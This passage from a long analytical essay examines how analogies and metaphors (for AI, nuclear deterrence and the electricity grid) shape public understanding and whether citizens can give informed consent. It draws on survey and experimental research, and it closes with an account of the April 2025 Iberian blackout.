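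Brugman and colleagues found almost no effect (0.04) when researchers changed only the vocabulary, for example by using war terms to describe the euro crisis. The effect was 0.22 when a comparison shaped the whole message, as in an article that covers an election as a contest of strategies. But an article about candidates' tactics contains different information from one about their policies, so part of the larger effect may not come from metaphor.

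An experiment on AI supports that suspicion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles to add or remove language that describes AI as if it were human, without changing the information. In one version, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among 815 participants, the wording had little or no effect on opinions about AI, including whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works. Opinions did shift among the 97 participants who instead read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic. Hou and colleagues add that years of exposure to human-like language could still have an effect, which a single session cannot measure.

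Replacing "autopilot" with "co-pilot" in a campaign would therefore probably change few votes. But a shift of 7.6 percentage points, the size found when people chose between patrols and education, could decide a close referendum. The two words also imply different things about whether a person is watching, and some of what they imply may be false. The crime experiments hardly test this, because "beast" and "virus" don't imply different facts about who runs Addison's police.

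### Feeling that one understands

An easy comparison might also make people think they understand a system better than they do. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works until they try. Someone may feel sure she knows how the grid copes with a heat wave, then find she can say only that "the power stations work harder".

*Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to politics by asking people to explain in detail how certain policies work. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower and held more moderate opinions about the policies. Giving reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not have these effects. In a further experiment, people who had tried to explain a policy gave less money to groups campaigning on it. The findings were attractive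 because they suggested that a simple question could calm a political argument.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the experiments with 306, 405 and 343 people, registering their plans in advance. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their opinions were as extreme as before, and they favoured their own political side just as much. Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who had to set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions.

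The finding that people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something has held up, but the finding that their opinions become more moderate has not. The first may be more useful for consent, at least if consent can be valid when a person knows how little she understands. Asking voters to explain a proposal before they vote on it seems an easy way to give them that knowledge, even if their opinions stay the same. The exercise probably would not help an official soften opposition to a project.

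None of these experiments gave people an analogy beforehand, so they do not test whether a phrase like "co-pilot" makes the illusion worse, though it plausibly does.

### Analogies for AI

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by LawAI in 2023, lists 55 metaphors for AI that policymakers can choose from. It groups them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. Each suggests different worries. Calling AI a product suggests that product-safety law can deal with it, although such law may do little about risks that arise while a company is still developing the system. Calling it "the new electricity" draws attention to how widely people will use it and who will gain. Comparisons with nuclear weapons draw attention to arms races between states. "Black box" emphasizes that AI is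 opaque, but can hide the value judgements people made when they built it. Some of the 55, such as "software" and "autonomous system", seem to be plain descriptions rather than analogies.

An analogy that would hardly move a voter can settle a court case, because judges have to fit new technology under existing rules. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators argued that the models are sophisticated collage tools that contain compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that a model is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would make training it much easier to defend under copyright law. An American court that sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine might give its maker some of the legal protection that websites have for content written by others, but if the court sees the chatbot as producing content of its own, the maker could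 be liable for what it writes.

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, offers another catalogue, with 49 types of metaphor for analysing debates about AI policy, derived from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. He calls well-chosen metaphors "highly persuasive". In the same paragraph, he cites Brugman and colleagues for an account of how metaphors work, but the effects Brugman and colleagues found were small.

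Catalogues like these show which comparisons are in circulation but not which ones ordinary people hold. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 4% chose a genie or something similar, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief. No comparison came close to a majority, so a leaflet that calls AI a co-pilot will reach people who already think of it as a calculator, a child or a fortune teller.

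Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to picture AI as a robot or a genie, while men more often pictured it as a search engine, a computer or a teacher. Over the period, the share of answers that made AI sound human rose by 34%. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score how warm and competent each answer made AI sound, and found that warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The last answers date from August 2024, and people may well picture AI differently now because it has changed so much since.

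Cheng and colleagues found that metaphors and the impressions they convey predict trust in AI and willingness to use it, though less strongly than their phrase "strongly predict" suggests. Age, gender, ethnicity, time and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors added 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6%. For willingness to use AI, the metaphors added 2% and the scores 5%. About four-fifths of the variation remained unexplained in both cases.

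These are also correlations. People may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it, and Cheng and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research published on the science and language blog Making Science Public, goes too far when it treats the result as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust. The survey is more useful for identifying what researchers have not yet studied. It found no detailed analysis of what people infer from the word "agent", or of the language of "guardrails" and "alignment", though a proposal for an AI-run system might well use all three terms.

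Experiments give a little more support for a causal link. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 Americans play a trust game, in which a player decides how much to rely on a partner who may not reciprocate. They varied whether the partner was a human or an AI, and how warm and competent it seemed. People trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partners seemed cold. So warmth can affect trust, but this experiment did not test metaphors. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) introduced an AI agent through metaphors such as a toddler or an experienced butler. Users rated the agent more highly after a metaphor that implied less competence, presumably because low expectations are easier to meet. A utility might therefore choose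 to describe its AI modestly, but that could also mislead voters if the AI will in fact make most of the decisions.

Gentner and Gentner's question, whether people reason from their analogies or only use them to talk, remains open for AI. Cheng and colleagues asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works and told them that accuracy did not matter. A person who answers "genie" may expect AI to grant wishes too literally, or may only mean that it is impressive. To find out, researchers would have to give that person problems that people would answer differently depending on whether they thought of AI as a genie or a search engine. Gentner and Gentner's battery and resistor problems did this for people who thought of electricity as flowing water or a moving crowd.

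### What an analogy would have to convey about risk

The plumbing analogy is a fairly good guide to how electric current behaves but a bad guide to its dangers. Running water is safe to touch, so the analogy alone would give someone no reason to avoid touching a bare wire, even if she had learned Ohm's law perfectly from it.

An analogy meant to support a choice about risk has to convey different relationships from one meant to explain how something works. For an AI-run power supply, voters would need to know who can overrule the AI and how much time that person would have, how far a mistake could spread, who would lose power first, and whether human operators could take back control. "Co-pilot" gives voters some idea of who is in charge but little about the rest, and it may mislead them about how mistakes spread. An error in one cockpit endangers one aircraft, while an error by an AI that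 runs a region's grid could affect every household at once. "Nuclear umbrella" similarly leaves out the threat behind the protection, since an ordinary umbrella protects people without threatening anyone.

Voters also need to know roughly how likely and how large the harm is, and analogies are poor at conveying quantities. In Gentner and Gentner's water model, the pipe is typically about 100 times as wide as its narrow section, and in their model with mice, the corridor is about 10 times as wide as the gate. In a real circuit, the resistor has about a million times the resistance of the wire. A student could understand every relation in either model and still misjudge the difference in resistance by a factor of thousands. A leaflet would therefore have to give the chance of a blackout in figures, alongside any comparison it used.

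Officials could test a leaflet before sending it out, much as Gentner and Gentner tested their students. They could give it to a few hundred people and ask what happens if the AI and the operator disagree while a line is failing, or which districts lose power first in a shortage. They should include questions that readers would get wrong by following the analogy, to see whether they know where it stops applying. They should also check what readers know about cockpits, since a wrong belief about cockpits may lead to a wrong answer about the AI. Asking people how well they understood the leaflet would not be enough, because people tend to overrate their understanding until they have to explain something.

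## Nuclear deterrence: consent presumed by those who decide

Britain and France decided to build nuclear weapons without telling their voters. Van Buuren (2025) writes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that both governments also hid the costs and the risks. Their citizens, and those of countries that rely on American weapons, have since heard nuclear strategy described as an umbrella, a shield or an insurance policy.

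### How deterrence works

Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with a loss greater than any gain from the attack. A nuclear-armed state makes this threat, keeps weapons that could carry it out even after an enemy strikes first, and tries to convince the enemy that it would use them.

The weapons most likely to survive a first strike are on submarines and mobile launchers, which an enemy cannot reliably find. Their crews could fire them days, weeks or months later. But somebody has to give the order, and one missile on the capital might kill everyone entitled to give it. Each new British prime minister therefore writes "letters of last resort", secret orders that submarine commanders open only if a nuclear attack has wiped out the government.

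It is harder to make the enemy believe the threat. Retaliation would do little for a country that had just been destroyed, though a large country might still save some of its people by hitting missiles the enemy had not yet fired. So leaders threaten a response they would have little reason to carry out after an attack.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that an uncertain threat can still deter. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 unit by attacking and lose 100 units if the victim retaliated. Attacking has an expected loss once the enemy puts the chance of retaliation above 1%, because 0.01 × 100 = 1. Some strategists conclude that an arsenal deters just by existing, whatever its owner says about using it, which they call existential deterrence. Others doubt that an enemy would calculate this way, so they want retaliation to be fast and nearly certain. The disagreement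 is hard to settle from history, because the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the enemy was deterred or never meant to attack.

### Umbrellas, shields and insurance

Deterrence is supposed to keep an enemy from launching missiles, but it stops none of them once they are launched, and states cannot reliably destroy fast ballistic missiles in flight. An umbrella, by contrast, has no effect on the weather but keeps people dry once it rains. Someone who takes the phrase "nuclear umbrella" as a guide might wrongly expect to be safe in a nuclear attack as long as her country's ally is strong enough.

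A German or Dutch citizen who pictures the American nuclear guarantee as an umbrella may be wrong about who controls it. An American president would decide whether to fire on her country's behalf, and firing could bring retaliation on American cities. The analogy leaves out that risk. It also leaves out the risk that the guarantee can make her country a target, since an air base that stores American bombs is an obvious one to attack.

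The word "shield" has the same main fault, and it invites confusion with missile defence, which is designed to intercept missiles. British ministers have often called Trident, the submarine-based missile system, an insurance policy. The comparison is right that Trident requires regular spending to guard against an unlikely disaster. But insurance compensates the owner after a disaster without preventing it, while deterrence is meant to prevent the disaster and offers only retaliation, not compensation, if it fails. The comparison also omits the risk of starting a war by accident, although false alarms have several times brought nuclear-armed states close to one.

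In 1985 the philosopher Steven Lee used a less comfortable comparison, to hostage-taking. Two governments each hold the other's civilians hostage and threaten to kill them if attacked. This conveys that the threat falls on people who have done nothing, that each side's restraint depends on the other's, and that nobody gains by carrying the threat out. It leaves out that these hostages go to work and school as usual, mostly without thinking about the threat. Onderco and Smetana, in *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons*, mention another comparison, between the American bombs in Europe and wedding rings. Taking a ring off is a signal, even though not wearing one means little. This explains fairly well why NATO governments hesitate to send the bombs home, but it gives the people living near them no information about the danger.

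German polls suggest that such language could matter. *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* (Horovitz and Onderco, 2023) reports that between 57% and 85% of Germans in surveys from 2015 to 2021 wanted the American weapons withdrawn, the American nuclear guarantee ended, or both. Yet when pollsters asked in 2019 whether Germany should "abandon nuclear protection", only about a third said yes. Horovitz and Onderco infer that Germans disliked the weapons but would not accept less security to have them removed. That may be right, and the bombs could leave Germany without ending the guarantee. But "protection", like "umbrella", implies safety, and some people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a threat to retaliate.

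### Dahl and the guardians

In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic politics was not working for atomic energy. Secrecy had let a few people control decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler's decisions had. He thought that ending the secrecy might not help, because the choices seemed to "defy wide popular understanding and control" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He did not know whether a healthy democracy was still adjusting to something new, or whether atomic energy was one of a growing number of problems that democratic theory had no answer for.

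*Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture Dahl gave in Chile, comes from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and begins with the case for guardianship, which he traces to Plato and Confucius. Guardians would know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and have the will to pursue it, which Dahl calls virtue. Corrupt regimes have abused the idea, but democracies have also fallen short of their ideals. Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest case for guardianship, because few policies are so complicated and none could harm so many people. Voters can repeal a foolish tax, but they may have no chance to correct a mistake that leads to nuclear war.

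Dahl replies that nuclear policy depends on moral questions that technical training does not answer. He lists five:

- Could fighting a nuclear war ever be justified?
- May a government risk such a war in order to prevent it?
- In what circumstances, if any, should it use the weapons?
- Which targets may it attack?
- When would surrender be better than fighting on?

The Pentagon's list had 60 military targets in Moscow. An expert can estimate how many people would die if the United States attacked them, but she cannot determine from that estimate whether the attack would be morally permissible. Dahl sees no reason to think that the officials who set nuclear policy judge such moral questions better than other people, and he suspects that their work may dull their moral sense.

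Dahl argues that training experts in ethics would not make them fit to be guardians, because no discipline combines the moral and technical knowledge a ruler would need, and people become experts by concentrating on one subject and neglecting others. Technical forecasts also rest on hunches about how the world tends to behave. In the 1970s the United States fitted many of its missiles with several independently aimed warheads each. Critics correctly warned that the Soviet Union would do the same, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the American centre that would warn of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply. The officer in charge of the briefcase with the president's launch codes later wrote that, from Johnson to Carter, no new president had more than one briefing on its contents, although the contents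 kept changing.

Another difficulty is that people's choices between risks depend on how the options are worded. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease would kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first, but most choose the second when the same programmes are described in different words. Sophisticated respondents are swayed by the wording as readily as naive ones.

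Dahl then imagines two nuclear strategies. One makes war less likely, but a war would kill nearly everyone in the United States. The other makes war more likely, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 30% under the second. On average, the first would kill about 10% of the population and the second about 7.5%. A person could still prefer the first because it gives a 90% chance that nobody dies, or the second because the country would survive either way. Experts would have to supply the figures, but their expertise would not settle the choice.

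Dahl's examples of failure show that experts make serious mistakes, but not that the public would have avoided them. Some of the critics who foresaw the Soviet response were presumably specialists too. His argument about moral judgment is stronger, but it doesn't show that citizens are ready to decide. Someone who thinks the nuclear umbrella stops missiles will weigh the wrong outcomes, however sound her values are.

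Dahl also distinguishes guardianship from delegation. A people that delegates power can take it back, while a people ruled by guardians can recover it only by revolution. He accepts that American nuclear officials are delegates by this test, because elected politicians have some control over them. That seems right for decisions about how many weapons to build, but a decision to fire them is closer to guardianship, because nobody could take the power back in time.

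### Limits from strategy and limits from the weapons

Van Buuren asks whether any democratic procedure could control nuclear weapons. Citizens might control them by electing representatives, by organizing in parties, unions and campaigns, or by taking part in decisions directly. She finds many obstacles, and argues that governments created some of them through the strategies they chose.

In the nuclear-armed states for which researchers have information, the executive decides whether to use the weapons. This is usually one person, with a few officials at most to check the order. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls this "thermonuclear monarchy". Defenders of sole authority say that a country under attack has only minutes to respond, but a government considering using nuclear weapons first usually has longer. In 1985 the United States estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe,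 it would have two or three days to decide whether to use them, which is enough time to consult a discreet group of legislators.

Even retaliation can wait if the submarines survive, and India plans to retaliate after a delay. Governments hurry mainly because their elected leaders might soon be dead, leaving unelected officers to decide. In trying to keep the decision with someone the voters chose, governments end up giving it to one person, who has no time to consult anyone else.

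Another strategic obstacle to consent is secrecy about what a government would really do. Suppose most citizens want their country to threaten retaliation but never to carry it out. They cannot openly debate that policy without greatly weakening the threat. Candidates who would never fire have to talk as if they would, so voters cannot choose between them and candidates who really would. When Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, said in 2015 that he would not use nuclear weapons, the head of the armed forces said it would worry him if that view came to power. American officials also keep nuclear documents secret for an average of 57 years, too long for voters to punish anyone for what is in them.

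A government that relied on existential deterrence could relax both limits, since it would need neither a guaranteed response nor a convincing promise to fire. Van Buuren doubts that this policy would be easy to agree on. Citizens would have to be sure that nobody will use the weapons and still believe that the enemy fears them, which she compares to doublethink.

Other limits come from the weapons themselves, and no change of strategy would remove them. People can obstruct a conventional war by refusing to enlist or by striking in the factories. A few people could start a nuclear war without such help, and it might be over within hours, before the public could withdraw its support. It would probably also kill many of the voters, judges and officials who might otherwise hold someone responsible. A parliament can revoke the authorization in peacetime by voting to disarm, but not during a nuclear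 war, when revoking it would matter most.

The weapons also threaten people who have no vote in any of the nine states that own them. The parliaments of allied countries may have chosen the alliance, but their citizens cannot vote an American president out of office. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons in the Netherlands, despite the largest protests in the country's history.

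Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are always incompatible with full democracy, though states could make their nuclear policies much more democratic. One of her reasons is that the weapons affect foreigners who have no vote. By that standard, few of a large country's important policies are democratic, since its carbon emissions and interest rates also affect people who cannot vote there. Her argument that nuclear destruction could end a people's self-government is harder to answer. She assumes for the sake of argument that deterrence prevents some attacks, and if so, giving it up could also end a people's self-government. That would be a reason to have the weapons, but it would not give the public control over them.

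Some political scientists are more willing to defend governments that ignore public opinion. *German public opinion on nuclear weapons*, a study of surveys from 2000 to 2023, argues that hosting American bombs was democratically legitimate even while most Germans opposed it, because a government must both respond to voters and protect their security, and these duties can conflict. The argument comes close to guardianship, but it remains democratic because voters can punish a government at the next election for hosting the bombs. They might not have that chance after a launch, since there might be no election.

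### Whether approving a budget is consent

Legislatures vote for nuclear weapons every year when they pass a defence budget. Van Buuren says this affirms democratic consent to keeping an arsenal but not to any particular use of it. Strictly, the vote gives authorization rather than consent, because a majority of legislators cannot consent for the citizens they outvote. Her distinction still applies, since authorizing an arsenal does not authorize any particular use of it. A parliament that pays for an army has not approved every war the army might fight, and in nearly all democracies the legislature has to approve a military operation separately.

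One could object that nuclear weapons are already in use, because a deterrent works by threatening people every day. Legislators who fund it know this, so they have authorized the threat. If the threat is sincere, they also seem to have authorized carrying it out in the circumstances that would trigger it, much as a council that arms its police has accepted that officers will sometimes shoot.

But the council can read the rules on when officers may shoot, and courts can examine each shooting afterwards. Legislators don't know in what circumstances a prime minister would fire, or at what, and on van Buuren's account telling them would weaken the threat. O'Neill's point that agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to everything it entails seems to hold for legislators too. A member of parliament who votes for "the deterrent" has approved the threat, but probably not the burning of a particular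 city. So van Buuren is right about the budget, mainly because governments keep the conditions for use secret.

### What Europeans know

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has studied whether citizens know enough about nuclear weapons for anyone to claim their informed consent. The Conversation (2019) published results from a June 2018 survey of 7,000 people aged 18 to 50. It covered Britain and France, which have their own weapons; Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which host American ones; and Poland and Sweden.

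On this account, nuclear policy presumes public consent in at least three ways. Because no defence exists against a nuclear attack, policymakers assume that everyone accepts being a possible victim of an enemy strike or an accident at home. They expect taxpayers in nuclear-armed states, and perhaps in host states, to pay for the weapons. They would also treat the citizens of a nuclear-armed state as implicitly supporting any strike its leader ordered. These are very different things to consent to, and many people would agree to pay for a deterrent without agreeing that a prime minister may kill a million people in their name.

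Only 3.6% of respondents could name all nine nuclear-armed states without adding a wrong one. About 69% named both the United States and Russia, which own over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. 44.5% thought Iran already had the bomb. Fewer than 22% knew roughly how many nuclear weapons exist. In Britain 2.9% of respondents, and in France 1.7%, came close to the official size of their own country's arsenal, which both governments publish. The article in *The Conversation* concludes that it is a massive overstatement to claim informed consent from people who know so little.

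The conclusion is hard to dispute, if only because nobody asked these people for their consent. But many of the questions test facts that people may not need to know in order to consent. If a British voter believes that her country has 100 warheads when it has about 200, correcting her would probably not change her mind. Van Buuren cites a 1954 estimate that ten large hydrogen bombs could destroy Britain, so either number could devastate most countries. A belief that Iran has the bomb matters more, because it affects whom she thinks the weapons are meant to deter. It also matters that only 57.5% knew that nuclear explosions cause mass fires, since people cannot judge a threat if they don't know what it would do.

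If informed consent means knowingly waiving certain expectations, a survey should ask about those expectations. It could ask whether NATO could stop a missile heading for the respondent's city, who can order a launch, and whether anyone could overrule that person. In a host country, it could also ask who would drop the bombs kept there (in Germany, German pilots with American permission). Someone who answered all of these correctly but couldn't name Pakistan as a nuclear power would be in a better position to consent than an expert on warhead numbers who believed NATO could stop the missile. The 2018 results therefore show widespread ignorance about nuclear weapons, but not exactly how much of it hinders informed consent.

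People wanted a say in nuclear policy even though they knew little about it. In an October 2019 talk in Vienna, summarized in VCDNP's *Europeans Facing Nuclear Weapons Challenges* (2019), Pelopidas reported that about 70% of respondents wanted a voice and a choice in nuclear policy and fewer than 30% supported existing policies. He used these figures to dispute the claims that guardianship is ordinary delegation and that the public likes its results. He also pointed out that the speed of missiles might justify giving one person the power to launch, but it does not explain why so few people decide whether to have the weapons and how many to have.

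The 70% figure is weaker evidence against delegation than Pelopidas suggests. People who want a voice may still want someone else to make the final decision, as most voters do about interest rates. The National Interest's *Will Russia's War on Ukraine Lead to Nuclear Proliferation in Europe?* describes another survey, in which 66% to 85% of respondents trusted NATO's nuclear decision-making. About 90% of those respondents were favourable to NATO, so they may not resemble the people Pelopidas surveyed. The figure on existing policies is stronger evidence against presumed consent, because officials can hardly claim that the public would agree if asked when most people asked do not.

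### Whether the war in Ukraine changed people's minds

Pelopidas compared polls from 2019 and 2024 in the same nine countries and found no rise in Europeans' support for nuclear weapons, according to the abstract of a talk he gave in September 2026 at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Many politicians and commentators think that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased that support. The polls also found that most people felt powerless over nuclear policy and underestimated how many of their fellow citizens wanted disarmament. This underestimate helps to explain how consent gets presumed. Opponents who think they are unusual are less likely to speak up, and officials may take their silence for agreement.

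*Hawks in the making?* (Onderco, Smetana and Etienne, 2023) found nearly the opposite. It surveyed the same people in September 2020 and June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine. Support for deterrence and willingness to use nuclear weapons had both risen, and far fewer people wanted the American bombs withdrawn.

The two findings can both be true. Questioning the same people twice is a good way to detect a change of mind, because a more hawkish second sample cannot explain the difference. But it shows opinion only at those two moments, and June 2022 was close to the height of the alarm. Polls from 2019 and 2024 would miss a rise that came and went in between. A change in Germany and the Netherlands, the two countries Onderco and colleagues studied, could also disappear in a comparison across nine countries.

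German polls fit this explanation. Horovitz and Onderco report that the share of Germans who thought the American bombs helped deter attacks rose from just under 40% in 2020 to around 60% in 2022. Support for withdrawing the bombs fell sharply in 2022 and recovered somewhat a year later. In 2023 Horovitz and Onderco predicted that German opinion would drift back towards disarmament once the war got less attention. Pelopidas's result for 2024 roughly matches their prediction, although it covered only Germany.

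The questions asked may also explain part of the difference. A person can believe that nuclear weapons deter attacks and still not want them. Onderco and Smetana found that most Germans, including members of parliament, opposed using nuclear weapons in all four situations they were given, yet believed that the bombs in Germany deterred attacks on NATO. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found broad support for both deterrence and disarmament. They also cite an American study in which nearly 60% of respondents backed a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranians to save 20,000 American soldiers, and another in which 65% wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the treaty that bans them.

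A person can support both deterrence and abolition without being confused, since she might want her country to keep its weapons until everyone gives them up. But a government could commission a poll on deterrence and a campaign group one on abolition, and each could claim public support. Even a steady majority for deterrence would show only that people accept the policy.

Public acceptance may still influence those who decide. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which public opinion affected the views of British parliamentarians, and of American and British officials, on using nuclear weapons. The effect was weaker when an enemy had already used one, which is when a leader would have the least time to consult anybody.

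### What voters and parliaments have been asked

Voters in several countries have decided about nuclear power stations, but they have rarely had a vote on nuclear weapons. The largest exception was in 1982, when ten American states and dozens of cities and counties held referendums on a "freeze", a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It won in every state except Arizona. States do not control nuclear policy, so the votes could not impose a freeze. California's measure, which passed with about 52%, only required the governor to write to the president and other officials in favour of one. Ronald Reagan opposed the idea, and both countries went on building weapons. Voters also had no chance to say whether the country should have nuclear weapons. Someone who wanted to abolish them and someone who thought the existing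 ones were enough could both vote yes.

Britain's House of Commons voted by 409 to 161 in 2007 to renew Trident, and by 472 to 117 in 2016 to replace the submarines that carry the missiles. These votes were more specific than a budget vote. The 2016 motion specified the number of submarines and endorsed keeping one at sea at all times. But 58 of the 59 members from Scotland, where the submarines are based, voted against it.

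During the debate a member asked Theresa May, the new prime minister, whether she would authorize a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes, and explained that a deterrent works only if enemies know that Britain is prepared to use it. If that is so, she had to say yes whatever she intended, and the members who voted that evening could not learn from her answer when she would order a strike.

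Parliaments in countries that host American bombs have had less to decide. *Nuclear Weapons in the Tweede Kamer* (Onderco and Joosen, 2022) reports that the Belgian, Dutch and Italian parliaments have voted on motions to send the bombs home or to sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons, while the German parliament has only debated them. Dutch members have been the most active, but the bombs remain in the Netherlands. Spain held a referendum in 1986, in which voters agreed to stay in NATO on terms that ruled out installing, storing or bringing in nuclear weapons. A poll reported in Euronews' *Where do Western Europeans stand on nuclear weapons* (2025) found that 76% of Spaniards oppose hosting American ones.

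The Swiss may be the only people who have voted on whether a decision to acquire nuclear weapons must go to a referendum. In 1962, when their government was considering nuclear weapons, about 65% of voters rejected a constitutional ban on them. The next year, about 62% rejected the referendum requirement. They left the choice to their representatives, who never built a bomb. This is real delegation, in Dahl's sense, and better evidence of authorization than any nuclear-armed democracy has, although Swiss women did not yet have the vote.

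## The electricity grid: consent inferred from use

Almost everyone uses the electricity grid, day and night, whereas few people ever come near a nuclear weapon. Grid operators can therefore argue, as a defence minister cannot, that people consent to the technology by using it. People ask for a connection, pay the bill and complain when the power goes off, which looks a lot like agreement. But it is not obvious what they would be agreeing to, since the usual explanations of the grid cover only part of how it works.

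### How a grid stays in balance

Batteries and reservoirs can store energy, but power lines can't, so the power going into a grid has to match the power coming out at every moment, including what the wires lose as heat. Europe's grids use alternating current, which flows back and forth 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz). Traditional power stations produce it with heavy generators that all spin in step, so the frequency of the current shows how fast they are turning.

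When a large power station fails, customers go on drawing as much power as before. The machines still spinning on the grid make up the shortfall from their own energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Inertia is the machines' tendency to keep turning, which slows these changes. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide for policymakers from an American national laboratory, explains that inertia covers a shortfall for a few seconds while other power stations detect the problem and raise their output. If they cannot raise it enough, automatic switches cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In most of the United States, this starts when the frequency drops from 60 Hz to 59.5 Hz, a change of less than 1%.

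A short formula gives the speed at which the frequency starts to fall:

rate of change = f0 × lost power / (2 × H × system size)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, and the system size is the total rated power of the spinning machines. H is the inertia constant, which ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) defines as the machines' energy of motion divided by their rated power. It is roughly how many seconds the machines could supply full power from their motion alone. If a 50 Hz grid with a system size of 100 gigawatts (GW) and an H of 4 seconds loses a 2 GW power station, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.125 Hz per second.

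The formula contains a 2 because energy of motion depends on the square of speed. The machines in the example hold 400 gigawatt-seconds of energy (4 × 100). In four seconds the shortfall takes 8 gigawatt-seconds, or 2%, which slows the machines by only about 1%. That is 0.5 Hz, the same as falling by 0.125 Hz per second for four seconds.

A fall of 0.125 Hz per second is fairly gentle. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, used a limit of 1 Hz per second in its *Project Inertia Phase II First Report* (2023), and treated a frequency below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz as a possible cause of total blackout. If nothing else responded, the grid in the example would take 20 seconds to reach 47.5 Hz, or 10 seconds with half the inertia. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and add little or no inertia, so a grid that relies on them has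 less time to respond. Denholm and colleagues point out that such a grid also needs less time, because the electronics can respond many times faster than a steam plant.

### The bathtub and the tandem

A common explanation compares the grid to a bathtub, in which the tap is the power stations, the drain is the customers, and the water level is the frequency. *Balancing and Frequency Control*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, uses a town's water tank instead, with pumps as the power stations. In both comparisons, the flow in has to match the flow out, and the level shows any mismatch. A wider tub would represent a grid with more inertia, because its level would fall more slowly. *The Government's Role in the Grid* uses a barrel to explain one way the grid partly corrects itself. Water drains from the barrel more slowly as the level drops, just as many electric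 motors use less power when the frequency falls.

In the bathtub analogy, the water level stands for frequency, and nothing corresponds to voltage. This is confusing for people who have learned the plumbing analogy for circuits, in which voltage is water pressure. Pressure at the bottom of a tank rises and falls with the water level, so they might expect voltage to rise and fall with frequency, but often it doesn't. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, while voltage varies from place to place and can be too high in one region when the frequency is normal everywhere.

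The other popular comparison is a tandem bicycle with many seats. Some riders pedal, like power stations, while others are just carried along, like customers, and the bike's speed is the frequency. Simple versions also leave out voltage. Denholm and colleagues, for example, compare inertia to a bicycle that coasts when its rider stops pedalling. But in Söder's *Explaining Power System Operation to Nonengineers* (2002), the riders must also keep the tandem upright, which stands for keeping the voltage right.

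Fassbinder and De Wachter (2005), in *The Electrical System as a Tandem Bicycle*, based their version on Söder's but made voltage the tension in the chain. They also added passengers who lean to one side, so some pedallers have to lean the other way. The leaning represents reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work. Fassbinder and De Wachter admit that their comparison isn't always accurate, and one inaccuracy later turned out to matter. Leaning on their bike does not affect the tension in the chain, but in a real grid, too much reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and too little lowers it. Their chain also goes slack when a pedaller's foot slips, which suggests that losing a power station always lowers the voltage.

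### What happened on 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were affected, and parts of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The panel concluded that the voltage had risen too high and that power stations had disconnected in a chain reaction. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, calls it the first European blackout of this kind.

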